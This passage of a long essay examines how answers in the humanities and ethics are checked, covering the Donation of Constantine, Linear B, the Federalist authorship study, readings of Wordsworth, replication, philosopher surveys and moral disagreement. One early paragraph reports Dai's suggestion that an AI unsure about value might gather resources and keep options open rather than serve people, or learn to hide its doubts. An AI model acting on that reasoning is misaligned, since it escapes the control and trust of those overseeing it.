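|---|---|---|---|
| Follow people's present values | Carries out their moral mistakes | Keeps mistakes they would have corrected | Works |
| Look for the moral truth and act on it | Works, if the system can find it | May do things that people would never endorse | Looks for something that isn't there |
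| Help people reflect, then follow the result | Works, if reflection leads to the truth | Works | Changes people's attitudes without making them any more correct |

Helping people to reflect looks like the safest choice, because it does no terrible harm whichever of the three views is right. But the label covers many different designs, and a system described as helping people reflect may be manipulating them. Dai's larger complaint is that designers often adopt one of these views without noticing. For example, someone who trains a system to copy people's current choices, without considering whether those people might later regret them, is treating present attitudes as final.

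Dai also argues that a system that reasons well should be unsure which theory of value is true, since nobody has settled the question. It therefore can't be certain that serving people is right. It might decide to gather resources and keep its options open until it knew more, as Dai thinks a wise person in its position would. He fears that training a system to be sure of its loyalty could distort its thinking about ethics or teach it to hide its doubts.

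A reader replied that the two jobs could go to different systems. One could do research in philosophy without acting on the results, and the other could follow instructions and have no opinions about ethics. This might work, but it is unclear whether anyone can keep the two jobs apart in a system capable enough to be useful. The people giving the instructions would then have to decide what to do about their own uncertainty.

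## How are answers in the humanities checked?

Neurath counted history as a science even though historians cannot repeat the past. They can still test their answers, and the best tests use independent evidence, meaning evidence that would be the same whichever answer people hoped for. Some answers in the humanities have passed such tests about as well as answers in science do.

### A forgery, a script and twelve essays

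Medieval popes sometimes defended their political power by citing the Donation of Constantine, a decree in which the emperor Constantine supposedly gave Pope Sylvester I authority over Rome and the western empire in the fourth century. In 1440 the Italian scholar Lorenzo Valla argued that it was a much later forgery. He pointed out that the decree lists "satraps" among the great men of Rome, although satraps were Persian governors and Romans of Constantine's time did not use the title for their own officials. It also names Constantinople as one of the chief seats of the Church, but later in the text Constantine says he is going to build a city there.

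The independent evidence was the Latin that people wrote in the fourth century, which survives in texts unrelated to the pope's powers. Valla was not neutral, since he worked for King Alfonso of Aragon, who was fighting the pope over Naples. But readers can look up how Romans used a word without trusting Valla, just as they can multiply 83 by 97 without knowing who found the factors. One anachronistic word would not have proved forgery, because a copyist might have added it to a genuine decree, but Valla found many. No historian of Constantine's time mentions a gift of half the empire either, and the German churchman Nicholas of Cusa had already cited that silence as evidence against the document in 1433.

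Linear B is a script on clay tablets from Crete and mainland Greece, most of them more than 3,000 years old. Michael Ventris, an English architect, deciphered it roughly as follows:

1. The American classicist Alice Kober had noticed that some words change their endings in a regular way. If each sign stands for a syllable, such changes show which signs probably share a consonant. Ventris used clues like this to arrange the signs in a grid, with one row for each consonant and one column for each vowel, before he knew how any of them sounded.
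2. He guessed that certain words found only on the Cretan tablets were names of Cretan towns, such as Knossos and Amnisos. This gave him the sounds of a few signs, and the grid then gave him the sounds of many others.
3. In 1952 he found, to his surprise, that many of the words were Greek.

A sceptic could still object that the spelling rules were very loose. The script does not distinguish "l" from "r" and leaves out many consonants at the ends of syllables, so a determined reader might find Greek words almost anywhere. The best answer came in 1953, when Carl Blegen, who had excavated tablets at Pylos, tried Ventris's values on one that Ventris had not used. Next to a drawing of a three-legged cauldron, the signs read *ti-ri-po-de*, "tripods". Next to drawings of other vessels, they read "four-handled", "three-handled" and "without handles", and each description matched its drawing. The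 drawings were independent evidence, because anyone can count handles without knowing Greek. A few scholars still rejected the decipherment, but they had to explain these matches as a coincidence or a trick.

Statisticians settled another question by counting words. In 1787 and 1788 Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published the Federalist papers, 85 essays in favour of the new American constitution, all under the name "Publius". Hamilton and Madison left lists of who wrote what, and both claimed the same twelve essays. In *Inference and Disputed Authorship* (1964), Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace tried to work out who wrote them. They couldn't tell the two men apart by sentence length, since both averaged about 35 words, so they looked at common words, which writers tend to use at a fairly steady rate whatever the subject. In the essays that are certainly his, Hamilton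 uses "upon" about three times per thousand words, while Madison uses it about 0.2 times.

They combined such evidence using Bayes' theorem:

odds on Madison after counting = odds before counting × (probability of the counts if Madison wrote the essay ÷ probability of the counts if Hamilton wrote it)

Suppose an essay of 2,000 words never uses "upon". On average Hamilton would have used it 6 times and Madison 0.4 times. If the word turns up at random, the probability of finding none is e^−6, or about 0.0025, for Hamilton, and e^−0.4, or about 0.67, for Madison. The second probability is about 270 times the first, so the absence of "upon" multiplies the odds that Madison wrote the essay by about 270. But writers often repeat a word they have just used, so Mosteller and Wallace preferred a formula that gives less extreme results.

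They combined the evidence from 30 words. For most of the disputed essays, the odds on Madison were many thousands to one. The weakest case was No. 55, at roughly 80 to 1. Someone who started out thinking Hamilton 100 times as likely as Madison to have written No. 55 would still lean slightly towards Hamilton. With the same starting odds for another essay, evidence of 100,000 to 1 would leave that person with odds of 1,000 to 1 on Madison.

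For the disputed Federalist essays, the independent evidence was the undisputed writing of Hamilton and Madison, neither of whom was thinking about how often he wrote "upon". Mosteller and Wallace could also test their method on essays whose author they already knew. The historian Douglass Adair had also favoured Madison in 1944, on different grounds. The calculation assumes that one of the two men wrote each essay. If someone else had written one, the result would still have favoured whichever of the two wrote more like that person.

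### What can a poem mean?

Interpretations are harder to check, because the evidence for one interpretation is usually another interpretation. We understand a poem by understanding its lines, but we often need an idea of the whole poem to understand a line. Philosophers call this the hermeneutic circle, after hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation.

In "Interpretation and the Sciences of Man" (1971), the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor argued that we cannot escape the "hermeneutical circle", in which we defend one interpretation by appealing to others. If you doubt my reading of one line, I can point to other lines, but I have to interpret those too, and you may read them differently. Taylor contrasted this with "brute data", evidence that nobody could question by offering another interpretation. He was writing mainly about social science, and he used the reading of texts as a model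 for understanding actions that have meaning for the people who perform them. He concluded that someone who cannot see the point of a good interpretation may need to change himself, and that further argument may not help.

The circle alone doesn't make interpretation worse than science, since on Quine's view scientists can't test their beliefs one at a time either. But biologists with rival theories can usually agree on what they see through a microscope. Taylor's claim is more troubling if critics have nothing similar to agree on, but a short poem shows that they sometimes have something.

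In the first verse of Wordsworth's "A slumber did my spirit seal", the speaker says he had no human fears, because "she" seemed beyond the reach of time. In the second, she has no motion or force, and neither hears nor sees. The poem ends with her "Rolled round in earth's diurnal course, / With rocks, and stones, and trees."

The dates rule out reading the poem as a lament for Wordsworth's daughter Catherine, who died at the age of three in 1812, twelve years after he published it. Evidence also counts against the critic Hugh Sykes Davies's 1965 suggestion that "she" is the speaker's own spirit, though the grammar allows it. Coleridge, to whom Wordsworth had sent the poem, called it an epitaph in a letter of 1799 and guessed that Wordsworth had been imagining his sister's death. Coleridge could have been mistaken, but he knew Wordsworth well, and his letter makes it more likely that "she"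 is a dead woman.

Two other readings are harder to choose between. The American critic Cleanth Brooks found horror in the last lines, where the woman has become one more object carried around by the turning earth. The English critic F. W. Bateson found consolation, because she has joined the life of nature and is in a way more alive than before. Each reading makes sense of every line. The rocks, for example, are lifeless objects in Brooks's reading and part of a living nature in Bateson's.

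E. D. Hirsch, an American literary theorist, used this example to show that a coherent reading need not be correct. In *Validity in Interpretation* (1967), he argued that a text means what its author intended to convey by the words, so an interpretation can be right or wrong. Interpreters can seldom be certain what the author intended, but they can judge which reading is more probable given what else they know about the author. Wordsworth often wrote as if rocks and trees were alive, so Hirsch thought Bateson's reading was probably nearer the truth, though it missed some of the poem's bleakness.

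The evidence is more mixed than Hirsch's verdict suggests. In "Tintern Abbey" (1798), Wordsworth describes "a motion and a spirit" that "rolls through all things", which sounds like Bateson's living universe. But the woman in the later poem has no motion and is merely rolled. Coleridge also supposed that Wordsworth wrote the lines in "some gloomier moment", which fits Brooks better. Wordsworth may have intended both the horror and the consolation, or may never have decided between them. If he never decided, no single reading is correct by Hirsch's own standard, though the one about Catherine is still wrong.

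Hans-Georg Gadamer, a German philosopher, had already rejected the author's intention as a standard in *Truth and Method* (1960). He held that the meaning of a text always goes beyond what its author had in mind. Readers come to a text with expectations from their own time. Gadamer called these prejudices, but he didn't think they were all bad, since nobody could understand anything without some. A text can surprise readers and make them revise their expectations. When they understand it, they combine its outlook with their own, which he called a fusion of horizons. Later readers with different questions will understand it differently. He compared this to a judge working out what an old law means for a case its makers never imagined.

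Hirsch objected that if a text's meaning changes with the reader, no reading can be wrong. He distinguished a text's meaning, which stays the same, from its significance, which is how that meaning relates to something else, such as a reader's life. A parent who has lost a daughter may find things in Wordsworth's poem that Wordsworth did not put there, and Hirsch would call this significance. Gadamer did not think every reading was acceptable, but he said he was describing what happens when people understand a text, not giving them a method. His account therefore does little to help us choose between Brooks's reading and Bateson's.

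The two philosophers are partly answering different questions. One is about what Wordsworth meant in 1799, which letters and other poems can help to answer. The other is about what we should look for when we read him, which is a question of value. Hirsch later acknowledged that value was involved, arguing that interpreters have an ethical duty to respect an author's intention unless a more important value overrides it. Someone who accepts this duty can test readings against the evidence, but the evidence cannot show that he ought to accept the duty.

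### Should scholars repeat each other's work?

After researchers repeated studies in medicine and psychology and could not reproduce many of the results, some scholars asked whether the humanities should test their results in the same way. Peels and Bouter, in *The possibility and desirability of replication in the humanities* (2018), argue that they should. They define a replication as an independent repetition of an earlier study that asks the same question and uses the same or similar methods. Their proposal covers research based on evidence, such as history and linguistics, but not purely theoretical work. *Replication and Computational Literary Studies* (Van Dalen-Oskam, 2020) reports that the Dutch Research Council, which had been funding replications in medicine and the social sciences, opened its programme to the humanities in 2019.

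De Rijcke and Penders (2018) reply in *Beyond replicability in the humanities* that the humanities "pursue meaning beyond truth". After confirming that Van Gogh painted *Sunset at Montmajour*, scholars still want to know what the painting meant in its culture, and that question can have several valid answers. Holbrook, Penders and de Rijcke add in *The humanities do not need a replication drive* that people who study medieval literature need a steady supply of competing readings. The three also fear that if funders expect replication everywhere, they will treat fields that cannot provide it as inferior.

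That fear is reasonable, but the argument that a study can't be replicated if its question has several valid answers is weaker. Peels and Bouter (2018) answer that replication may be possible even then. Someone who repeats a study of Wordsworth's poem can find out whether the letters and other poems support a reading, without claiming that it is the only good one. Answers also vary outside the humanities. The Max Planck Institute's *Felix Rusche contributed as an analyst to a large-scale international replication study* (2026) describes a project in which nearly 500 analysts often reached different conclusions from the same social-science data.

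Peels and several colleagues then tried to replicate a chapter by the historian John Hedley Brooke, first published in 1991. Part of it examines the sociologist Robert Merton's claim that Puritan values encouraged practical science in seventeenth-century England. Brooke was doubtful, partly because of a count of early members of the Royal Society, England's main scientific body. Most Puritans supported Parliament in the Civil War, but of the 162 members old enough to have taken sides, only 38 had supported Parliament and 85 had supported the king.

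Hans Van Eyghen, who led the replication, went back to Brooke's sources and added new ones. He agreed that they show no special link between Puritanism and science, but found that they supported Merton more than Brooke had allowed. For example, five of the ten most active members had been on Parliament's side, and Parliament's supporters were more common among the practical scientists. Some sources supported two readings about equally well, but others did not. *Replication in the Humanities in Action* (Peels, Pear and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Thomas Sprat, who compared the new science with the Reformation. His comparison turned out to be poor evidence for Merton because he was a royalist writing propaganda for the Royal Society.

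Rachel Pear led a second study, which asked Brooke's question about Jewish responses to Copernicus. Brooke reports that her findings fitted his approach, since Jewish writers who were open to the new astronomy had not first needed anything like the Reformation. But he wonders what a direct replication adds to a good book review. A reviewer in 1993 had already spotted one of the gaps that Van Eyghen found. Peels and colleagues reply that reviewers may miss things because nobody requires them to check a book systematically.

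The historians Pim Huijnen and Pieter Huistra accept that scholars should follow a colleague's footnotes back to the sources. But they think it is a mistake to start again from the question and expect the same answer, because a historian's background shapes the result. They say only identical twins could be expected to agree. Van Eyghen still agreed with most of Brooke's conclusions, but Brooke sat on the project's advisory board and commented on drafts, which weakens the evidence. Even Holbrook, one of the critics, told the board that skilled historians using the same methods and sources would probably get similar results in a study like this one.

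Art historians have tested an attribution in the same way. Museums in The Hague and Nuremberg each own one of two nearly identical portraits of the young Rembrandt. In 1998–99 researchers concluded that he had painted the Nuremberg portrait and that someone in his studio had copied it to make the one in The Hague. The Hague portrait has a drawing under the paint, which suggests that somebody transferred the image, and Rembrandt is not known to have worked that way. Rulkens, Peels and colleagues (2025), in *The attribution of two portraits of Rembrandt revisited*, repeated the study with the old methods and then with newer ones, and confirmed both conclusions.

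They also brought the paintings together for a group of experts to compare. In *Two portraits of Rembrandt revisited*, Rulkens (2024) explains that each expert judged the paintings alone and filled in a form, then discussed them with the others under an independent chair and filled in a second form. This makes it easier to see whether people changed their minds because of a good argument or a forceful colleague. The experts reached the same conclusions but gave partly different reasons and weighed the evidence differently.

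The wood provided evidence that did not depend on anyone's judgment of Rembrandt's style. Domínguez-Delmás (2025), in *A replication study in dendrochronology*, remeasured the tree rings in both panels. The original researcher had counted one ring too many in the Nuremberg panel and missed another, but the two mistakes cancelled out, and his date of 1606 for the last ring was right. On the figures he used, the oak was probably felled between 1615 and 1630, which fits a portrait from about 1629. The same tree also supplied the panel for a painting by someone in Rembrandt's circle, so the wood can help date the portrait but can't show whether Rembrandt or one of his pupils painted it.

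Charlotte Rulkens has since used her procedure on an altarpiece in Antwerp. VU Amsterdam's *Original works by Rembrandt and Rubens* (2026) reports that the experts agreed that Rubens painted part of it, and were 93.8% certain on average, but did not fully agree about which parts. To learn how often such experts are right, rather than how confident they are, we would have to test them on paintings whose authorship is known, as Mosteller and Wallace tested their method on known essays.

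### From lost facts to judgments of merit

The table sorts questions in the humanities by how people can check the answers. The last three examples are Mumford's.

| Kind of question | Example | What can check an answer | How good the check is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost fact | What did Luther do on a day that left no record? | A new document, if one survives | Excellent if it turns up; otherwise there is none |
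| Attribution | Who wrote Federalist No. 55? | Style, materials, dates and records | Often very good |
| Causal explanation | What caused the First World War? | Records of decisions; comparison with similar crises | Good for what people did, weaker for what would have happened otherwise |
| Interpretation | What does *Heart of Darkness* mean? | The text, the language of its time, the author's other writing | Good at excluding readings, but may leave several |
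| Judgment of merit | Is the *Mona Lisa* more beautiful than the *Venus de Milo*? | Facts about the works, as far as they bear on merit | Good for the facts; philosophers disagree about the rest |

Causal explanations come in the middle because they combine different kinds of questions. Records show that in July 1914 the Kaiser promised to support Austria-Hungary against Serbia. To say that the promise caused the war, a historian also has to judge what would have happened without it, and nobody can rerun that month. She can compare it with July 1913, when Germany discouraged Austria-Hungary from attacking Serbia and no general war followed. But the recent assassination of the heir to the Austrian throne also set 1914 apart, so the comparison supports her explanation without proving it.

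Judgments of merit are the only kind in the table that are always value-laden. In "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* about two men who tasted wine from a barrel. Both said it was good, but one noticed a slight taste of leather and the other of iron. Everyone laughed at them until somebody emptied the barrel and found an old key on a leather strap. The key was independent evidence that the men could taste leather and iron, but it didn't show that the wine was good. Hume proposed that the standard of taste is the joint verdict of critics with such fine perception, wide experience and no prejudice. Even if he was right, this standard can settle a question only when those critics agree.

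## Do experts agree more on technical questions than on moral ones?

Experts agree more on technical questions than on moral ones once the technical answers are in textbooks. But scientists often disagree about questions they are still working on, and larger majorities of philosophers agree on some moral questions than on most questions about the mind or free will.

### What philosophers believe

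In 2009 the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers ran the PhilPapers Survey, asking 1,974 philosophers at 99 leading departments, mostly in English-speaking countries, for their views on 30 questions. *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys* reports that 931 (47%) replied. In 2020 the two ran a longer survey with 100 questions. They wrote to 7,685 philosophers around the world who publish in English or teach in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. Everyone got 40 main questions and at least 10 of the other 60. The figures here count people who leaned towards an answer together with those who accepted it.

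In 2009, 56% of respondents favoured moral realism and 28% rejected it. In 2020 the figures were 62% and 26%, though they aren't directly comparable, because the second survey covered a wider group and its percentages exclude people who skipped the question. About 69% of the 2020 respondents were cognitivists and 21% were noncognitivists, so a sizeable minority still holds the positivists' view of moral judgments.

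The table gives the 2020 results for some other questions, starting with the largest majority.

| Question | Value-laden? | Most popular answer | Next most popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is abortion permissible in the first three months, without special circumstances? | Yes | Yes, 81.7% | No, 13.1% |
| Is there an external world that we can know about? | No | Yes, 79.5% | Reality is mental, 6.6% |
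| Is capital punishment permissible? | Yes | No, 75.1% | Yes, 17.7% |
| Is there a god? | No | No, 66.9% | Yes, 18.9% |
| Should you turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one? | Yes | Yes, 63.4% | No, 13.3% |
| Do people have free will? | No | Yes, and determinism is no threat to it, 59.2% | Yes, but only because determinism is false, 18.8% |
| Should you push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley and save five? | Yes | No, 56.0% | Yes, 22.0% |
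| Is the mind physical? | No | Yes, 51.9% | No, 32.1% |
| Is it permissible to eat animals in ordinary circumstances? | Yes | Yes, 48.0% | No, but eating eggs, milk and so on is, 26.5% |
| Is the continuum hypothesis definitely true or definitely false? | No | Yes, 37.7% | No, 28.7% |
| Which general theory of ethics is right? | Yes | Virtue ethics, 37.0% | Deontology, 32.1% |

Value-laden questions appear at both the top and the bottom of the table. More philosophers think early abortion is permissible than think we can know about an external world. They agree much less about theories of ethics. Virtue ethics starts from what a person of good character would do. Deontology starts from duties that can forbid an act even when it would have the best results. Consequentialism, which 30.6% chose, judges acts by their results. People in all three groups can oppose capital punishment for different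 reasons, since one may object that it doesn't deter murderers and another that the state has no right to kill.

The large majorities may be better evidence about who becomes a philosopher than about abortion. In the same survey, 53% favoured socialism and 30% capitalism, and a survey of Catholic theologians would surely give a different result on abortion. Philosophers also rarely change their minds. Among the people who answered in both 2009 and 2020, most views gained or lost less than two percentage points relative to their rivals. One of the largest shifts, of about six points, was towards not turning the trolley.

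### Chalmers's case that philosophers have not converged

In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), Chalmers argues that philosophers have converged on the truth about their big questions far less than mathematicians and natural scientists have. Convergence here means an increase in agreement over some period. Chalmers measures it on the questions people considered big at the start of the period, since people often call a question big today because they still disagree about it.

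One way to measure agreement, which he mentions in a note, compares how often people disagree with how often they would disagree by chance:

agreement = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Two people who choose at random between two answers disagree half the time. Agreement can be measured against that rate, so that random choice scores 0 and unanimity scores 1. Of the respondents in 2020 who chose a side, about 70% were moral realists. Two of these respondents picked at random would disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, so the agreement score is 1 − 0.42/0.5 = 0.16. On abortion, where the majority is about 86%, the score is 0.52. A 70% majority is therefore much closer to random choice than to unanimity.

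Nobody surveyed philosophers in 1809 or 1909, so Chalmers relies partly on a comparison with mathematics. In 1900 David Hilbert listed 23 problems for mathematicians to work on. They have clearly solved about ten and partly solved seven more. In 1912 Bertrand Russell published *The Problems of Philosophy*, and philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of the problems in it. The comparison is a little unfair, since Hilbert chose problems he hoped mathematicians could solve, while many of Russell's had already gone unsolved for centuries. But it would be hard to find a list of philosophical problems that philosophers have solved to the same extent.

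Chalmers thinks philosophers fail to converge because an argument's opponents can nearly always reject a premise without giving up much. For example, someone might argue that it is wrong to cause great suffering for a minor pleasure, that factory farming does this, and that buying its products is therefore wrong. A critic can reply that animal suffering matters less than human suffering, or that one shopper makes no difference. Each side then improves its case, and both end up with better versions of the views they started with, which Chalmers calls "sophisticated disagreement". Someone who denies that 83 × 97 = 8,051 has no comparable premise to reject.

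He acknowledges that philosophers have refuted many specific theories and understand the arguments much better than their predecessors did. He also mentions that they may have converged on some moral questions, such as whether all people are equal, as part of a wider change in society.

Philosophers disagree about ethics and about whether moral realism is true, but they disagree just as much about questions that have nothing to do with value, such as whether the mind is physical. Their disagreement about ethics may therefore be due to something that makes philosophy hard in general. Chalmers considers another explanation, that philosophers fail to agree because there are no facts for them to agree on, and he has some sympathy with it about ethics. But few philosophers conclude from their disagreement about the mind that there is no fact about whether it is physical.

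Human beings may not be clever enough for philosophy. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen argues that philosophy must require some minimum level of intelligence, and that our record suggests we are not far above it. He thinks it would be a strange coincidence if we were only just above it, so we are probably below it. Chalmers replies that the coincidence may not be so strange, since we seem to be only just clever enough for a great deal of science and mathematics. He adds that if van Inwagen is right, people might still get answers by building artificial beings more intelligent than themselves.

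### Solved problems and questions that leave philosophy

Stoljar, in *Is there Progress in Philosophy?*, is more optimistic. He thinks philosophers have solved some of their most famous problems and have failed to notice because they now discuss new problems on the same topics. One of his examples is Hume's problem of induction, which he presents as a conflict between three claims:

1. A belief about the world is reasonable only if it comes from perception or follows logically from beliefs that do.
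2. Beliefs about the future don't come from perception or follow logically from beliefs that do.
3. Some beliefs about the future are reasonable, such as your belief that you won't fly to the moon in the next ten minutes.

Hume gave up claim 3. Almost all philosophers now reject claim 1, because evidence can make a belief reasonable by making it probable. Stoljar's other example is Descartes's argument that the mind is not material. Descartes assumed that matter is simply extension in space, and thought we understand extension well enough to see that it can't produce thought. Later scientists and philosophers decided that matter is whatever fills space, and knowing geometry isn't enough to know everything about that.

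People still argue about induction and the mind, but Stoljar says that a new problem doesn't cancel the solution to an old one. If a historian shows that the First World War caused the Second, she has made progress, even though we can still ask what caused the First. Stoljar thinks philosophers overlook their successes because they expect the wrong sort of solution. They expect somebody to explain a puzzling thing in terms of something else, deny that it exists, or declare it a basic feature of the world, when the right response may be to give up an assumption that created the puzzle.

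*Is There Progress in Philosophy? The Case for Taking History Seriously* (2018) replies that some controversies about the mind are essentially unchanged since the seventeenth century. Many philosophers would also say that solving Hume's problem requires explaining why past observations make predictions probable, and that rejecting claim 1 doesn't do that. Stoljar is right that a question can change while its topic stays the same, but whether he has described a solved problem or only the easiest part of one depends on what counts as the problem.

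Neither of his examples is about ethics, but the history of moneylending provides a similar one that is. Thomas Aquinas thought it was unjust to charge interest because money, like wine, is used up when we use it, and nobody may charge both for the wine and for drinking it. Later theologians allowed lenders to ask for compensation for profits they could have made with the money themselves. Most people in Europe now ask only which rates and terms are exploitative. This looks like moral progress of Stoljar's kind, although many Muslims still consider all interest wrong and would say that Europeans simply began to ignore the arguments against it.

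Philosophers also lose credit for questions that people stop calling philosophical once they find reliable ways to answer them. This happened with physics, psychology, economics and linguistics, which were all once parts of philosophy. Comparing the questions that remain in philosophy with those in physics therefore leaves out many of philosophy's successes. Something similar has happened to parts of ethics. Psychologists and economists now do much of the research on happiness that Neurath hoped for, leaving philosophers with the question of how much happiness matters.

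Chalmers accepts that the departure of settled fields from philosophy biases the comparison, but he doesn't think it explains everything. Even since 1909, after physics had left, philosophers have converged much less than physicists. The new sciences have also often left the biggest questions unanswered. Psychologists, for example, have learned a lot about memory and vision without settling whether the mind is physical. And the departure of the settled fields doesn't explain why the questions that remain in philosophy are still unsettled.

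### How much do scientists disagree?

In *The Hierarchy of the Sciences?* (1983), the American sociologist Stephen Cole drew on seven years of his own studies comparing the natural and social sciences. He distinguished a field's core, the few ideas that nearly everyone in it accepts, from its research frontier, where people produce new work. At the frontier, he found no systematic difference in agreement between fields such as physics and fields such as sociology. In a related 1981 study, he and two colleagues sent 150 grant proposals in physics, chemistry and economics to a second set of reviewers. The new reviews would have reversed the decision on about a quarter of the proposals, in the natural sciences as well as in economics.

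According to the reference article *Hard and soft science*, Cole did find that textbooks in the soft sciences rely more on recent work, which suggests that their cores are less settled. When McFarland, another sociologist, and his colleagues used the language of published articles to measure agreement in eight disciplines, the hard sciences' scores differed consistently from those of the social sciences. But shared language is an imperfect sign of shared belief, since realists and expressivists use the same words and disagree about what they mean.

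Daniele Fanelli used a different sign of hardness, the share of papers that support the hypothesis they test. He reasoned that data and theory constrain researchers less in softer fields, so they should find it easier to get the results they expect. In *“Positive” Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences* (2010), he examined 2,434 papers and found support for the hypothesis in about 70% of those in space science and over 90% of those in psychology and psychiatry. This fits his prediction, but psychologists may also choose safer hypotheses or find it harder to publish negative results. *A surge of p-values between 0.041 and 0.049 in recent decades* describes a later study in which Fanelli found that the share of positive results across 4,656 papers rose from 70% in 1990 to 86% in 2007, and rose faster in the social sciences than in the physical sciences.

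Replications provide a more direct test. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of psychologists, reported repeating 100 published psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97% had found a statistically significant effect, but only 36% of the replications did, and the effects in the replications were on average about half as big. In 2025 the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative reported on 47 experiments in laboratory biology. Between 15% and 45% held up, depending on how strictly the researchers defined success. In 2026 a project called SCORE published replications of findings from 164 papers in the social and behavioural sciences, and about half the papers held up. A failed replication doesn't prove that the original result was false, because the new study may have gone wrong or differed in some important way. But this many failures would be hard to explain unless a good number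 of the original results were mistaken.

Experts can disagree even when they have the same data. Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same records and asked whether football referees are more likely to send off players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same brain scans and nine hypotheses to test. No two teams analysed the scans in exactly the same way. Most teams agreed on four of the hypotheses, with 84% reporting an effect on one and only about 6% on each of the other three. They were more divided on the remaining five, where between a fifth and two-fifths reported an effect.

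Nate Breznau and colleagues (2022) asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. Of more than 1,200 statistical estimates, about 58% showed no clear effect, 25% showed that support fell and 17% showed that it rose. The teams' expertise and their prior beliefs about immigration explained very little of the variation. Most of it seems to have come from small decisions about how to analyse the data.

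These studies are mostly about human behaviour and biology, where many causes operate at once, so they don't show that chemists disagree this much. They do show that researchers can accept the same methods for answering a question and still disagree about the answer. But researchers discovered the problem by using those methods more carefully. Psychologists who doubted a result could repeat the experiment with more people, and many of their colleagues changed their minds when the result didn't hold up, whereas the moral argument about factory farming can't be settled by repeating an experiment with a larger sample.

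### The abc conjecture

Even mathematicians sometimes disagree about whether someone has proved a theorem. The abc conjecture concerns whole numbers a and b with no common factor, and their sum c. It compares c with r, the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. Usually r is bigger than c. For 4 + 5 = 9, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so r is 30. But for 1 + 8 = 9, the primes are 2 and 3, so r is only 6. The conjecture says that c is rarely much bigger than r. More precisely, if we raise r to any fixed power greater than 1, even 1.001, only finitely many sums have a c bigger than the result.

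In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, a respected mathematician at Kyoto University, posted four papers, totaling about 500 pages, that he said proved the abc conjecture. The papers used a theory he had developed largely by himself, and few people could follow it. In 2018 two German mathematicians, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, spent several days in Kyoto discussing the proof with him. They concluded that a crucial step, Corollary 3.12, did not follow. Mochizuki replied that they had oversimplified his theory by treating different objects as if they were the same. His institute's journal, which he edited, published the papers in 2021, though he took no part in the decision.

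A small group of mathematicians accept the proof, but most other number theorists who have commented consider the conjecture unproved. Kirti Joshi, at the University of Arizona, says he has found a way to repair the argument, but Mochizuki and Scholze both reject his version. In 2023 a Japanese businessman offered a million dollars for a paper that exposed a fundamental flaw in the theory. By 2025 Mochizuki was writing favourably about translating it into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

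This dispute has lasted longer than many moral ones and become just as bitter. But the two sides can point to the line where they disagree, and nearly everyone would accept a complete Lean proof of the right statement. Philosophers who disagree about eating animals have no procedure that both sides would accept in advance.

### Does moral disagreement show that there are no moral facts?

J. L. Mackie thought that moral disagreement supported his error theory. He didn't argue simply that people disagree and so there are no facts, since he knew that scientists disagree as well. His argument compares explanations and goes roughly like this:

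1. People in different societies, and often in the same one, disagree deeply about morality.
2. When scientists disagree, it is usually because their evidence is incomplete. Moral disagreements are better explained by the different ways of life that people grow up in.
3. If so, people's moral beliefs are probably not responses to moral facts.
4. So we have less reason to believe that there are any such facts.

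Mackie suggested, for example, that people approve of monogamy because they live in monogamous societies, rather than the reverse. This is at least the kind of positive argument Dworkin demanded. It doesn't rule out moral facts that nobody can detect, but a realist who relied on those would have to admit that our moral beliefs are true only by luck.

Realists usually dispute the second step. In the 1980s David Brink pointed out that many moral disagreements depend on disagreements about ordinary facts, such as whether executions deter murderers. He added that a realist needn't expect every dispute to have an answer, because some options may be equally good or impossible to compare. David Enoch mentions self-interest. Rich people have a reason to want to believe they needn't give most of their money to the poor, whereas hardly anybody gains by believing that 83 × 97 is 8,052. If moral questions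 affect people's interests more than mathematical ones do, people will disagree about them more even if both have answers.

These explanations cover a lot of moral disagreement, but probably not all of it. In the 1990s the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett sent letters to employers across the United States from a fictional job applicant. In one version he admitted to killing a man in a fight after the man boasted in a bar of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée. In another he admitted to stealing cars. Employers in the South and West replied more sympathetically to the first letter than employers in the North did, but the regions did not differ in their replies to the second. The employers had no personal stake in the fight, and it is hard to see what ordinary fact they disagreed about. They seem to have disagreed about how much an insult to a man's honour excuses.

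The footbridge case is even harder for Brink and Enoch to explain. The philosophers who answered all had the same facts, which the description of the case supplies, and none of them stood to gain from either answer. Yet 56% would not push the man and 22% would. A realist could say that the case is borderline, though many people on each side think the answer is clear. A better reply is that philosophers in the same survey were just as divided about free will and the mind. If the division over the footbridge showed that there was no fact about what to do, similar reasoning would threaten facts about the mind too. Enoch also points out that philosophers disagree about the argument from disagreement, so if disagreement among informed people were enough to show that a question has no answer, there would be no answer to whether that argument works.

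Mackie could reply that disagreement is only part of his argument, which depends on whether we can explain people's beliefs without moral facts. That is fair, but we don't have a convincing explanation of philosophers' views on the footbridge case, with or without moral facts. Upbringing doesn't obviously explain why two people from similar families, who studied in the same department, disagree about pushing the man.

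Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, ended *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with another reason not to give up on moral agreement. He thought belief in God had held back moral reasoning for most of history, and that before about 1960 very few people had made non-religious ethics their life's work. He named Confucius, Hume and Henry Sidgwick among the exceptions. Because the subject was so young, he said, nobody could yet predict whether people would come to agree about it as they do in mathematics.

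More than 40 years later, no general theory of ethics has a majority among philosophers. This is slight evidence against Parfit's view, though mathematics also took a long time. In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit argued that the best versions of Kant's ethics, of consequentialism and of the view that morality rests on principles nobody could reasonably reject all support the same principles. He compared their defenders to people climbing the same mountain from different sides. Several critics objected that he had changed the theories to make them agree, and that many Kantians and consequentialists would not recognise the results as their own.

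### What does agreement about slavery prove?

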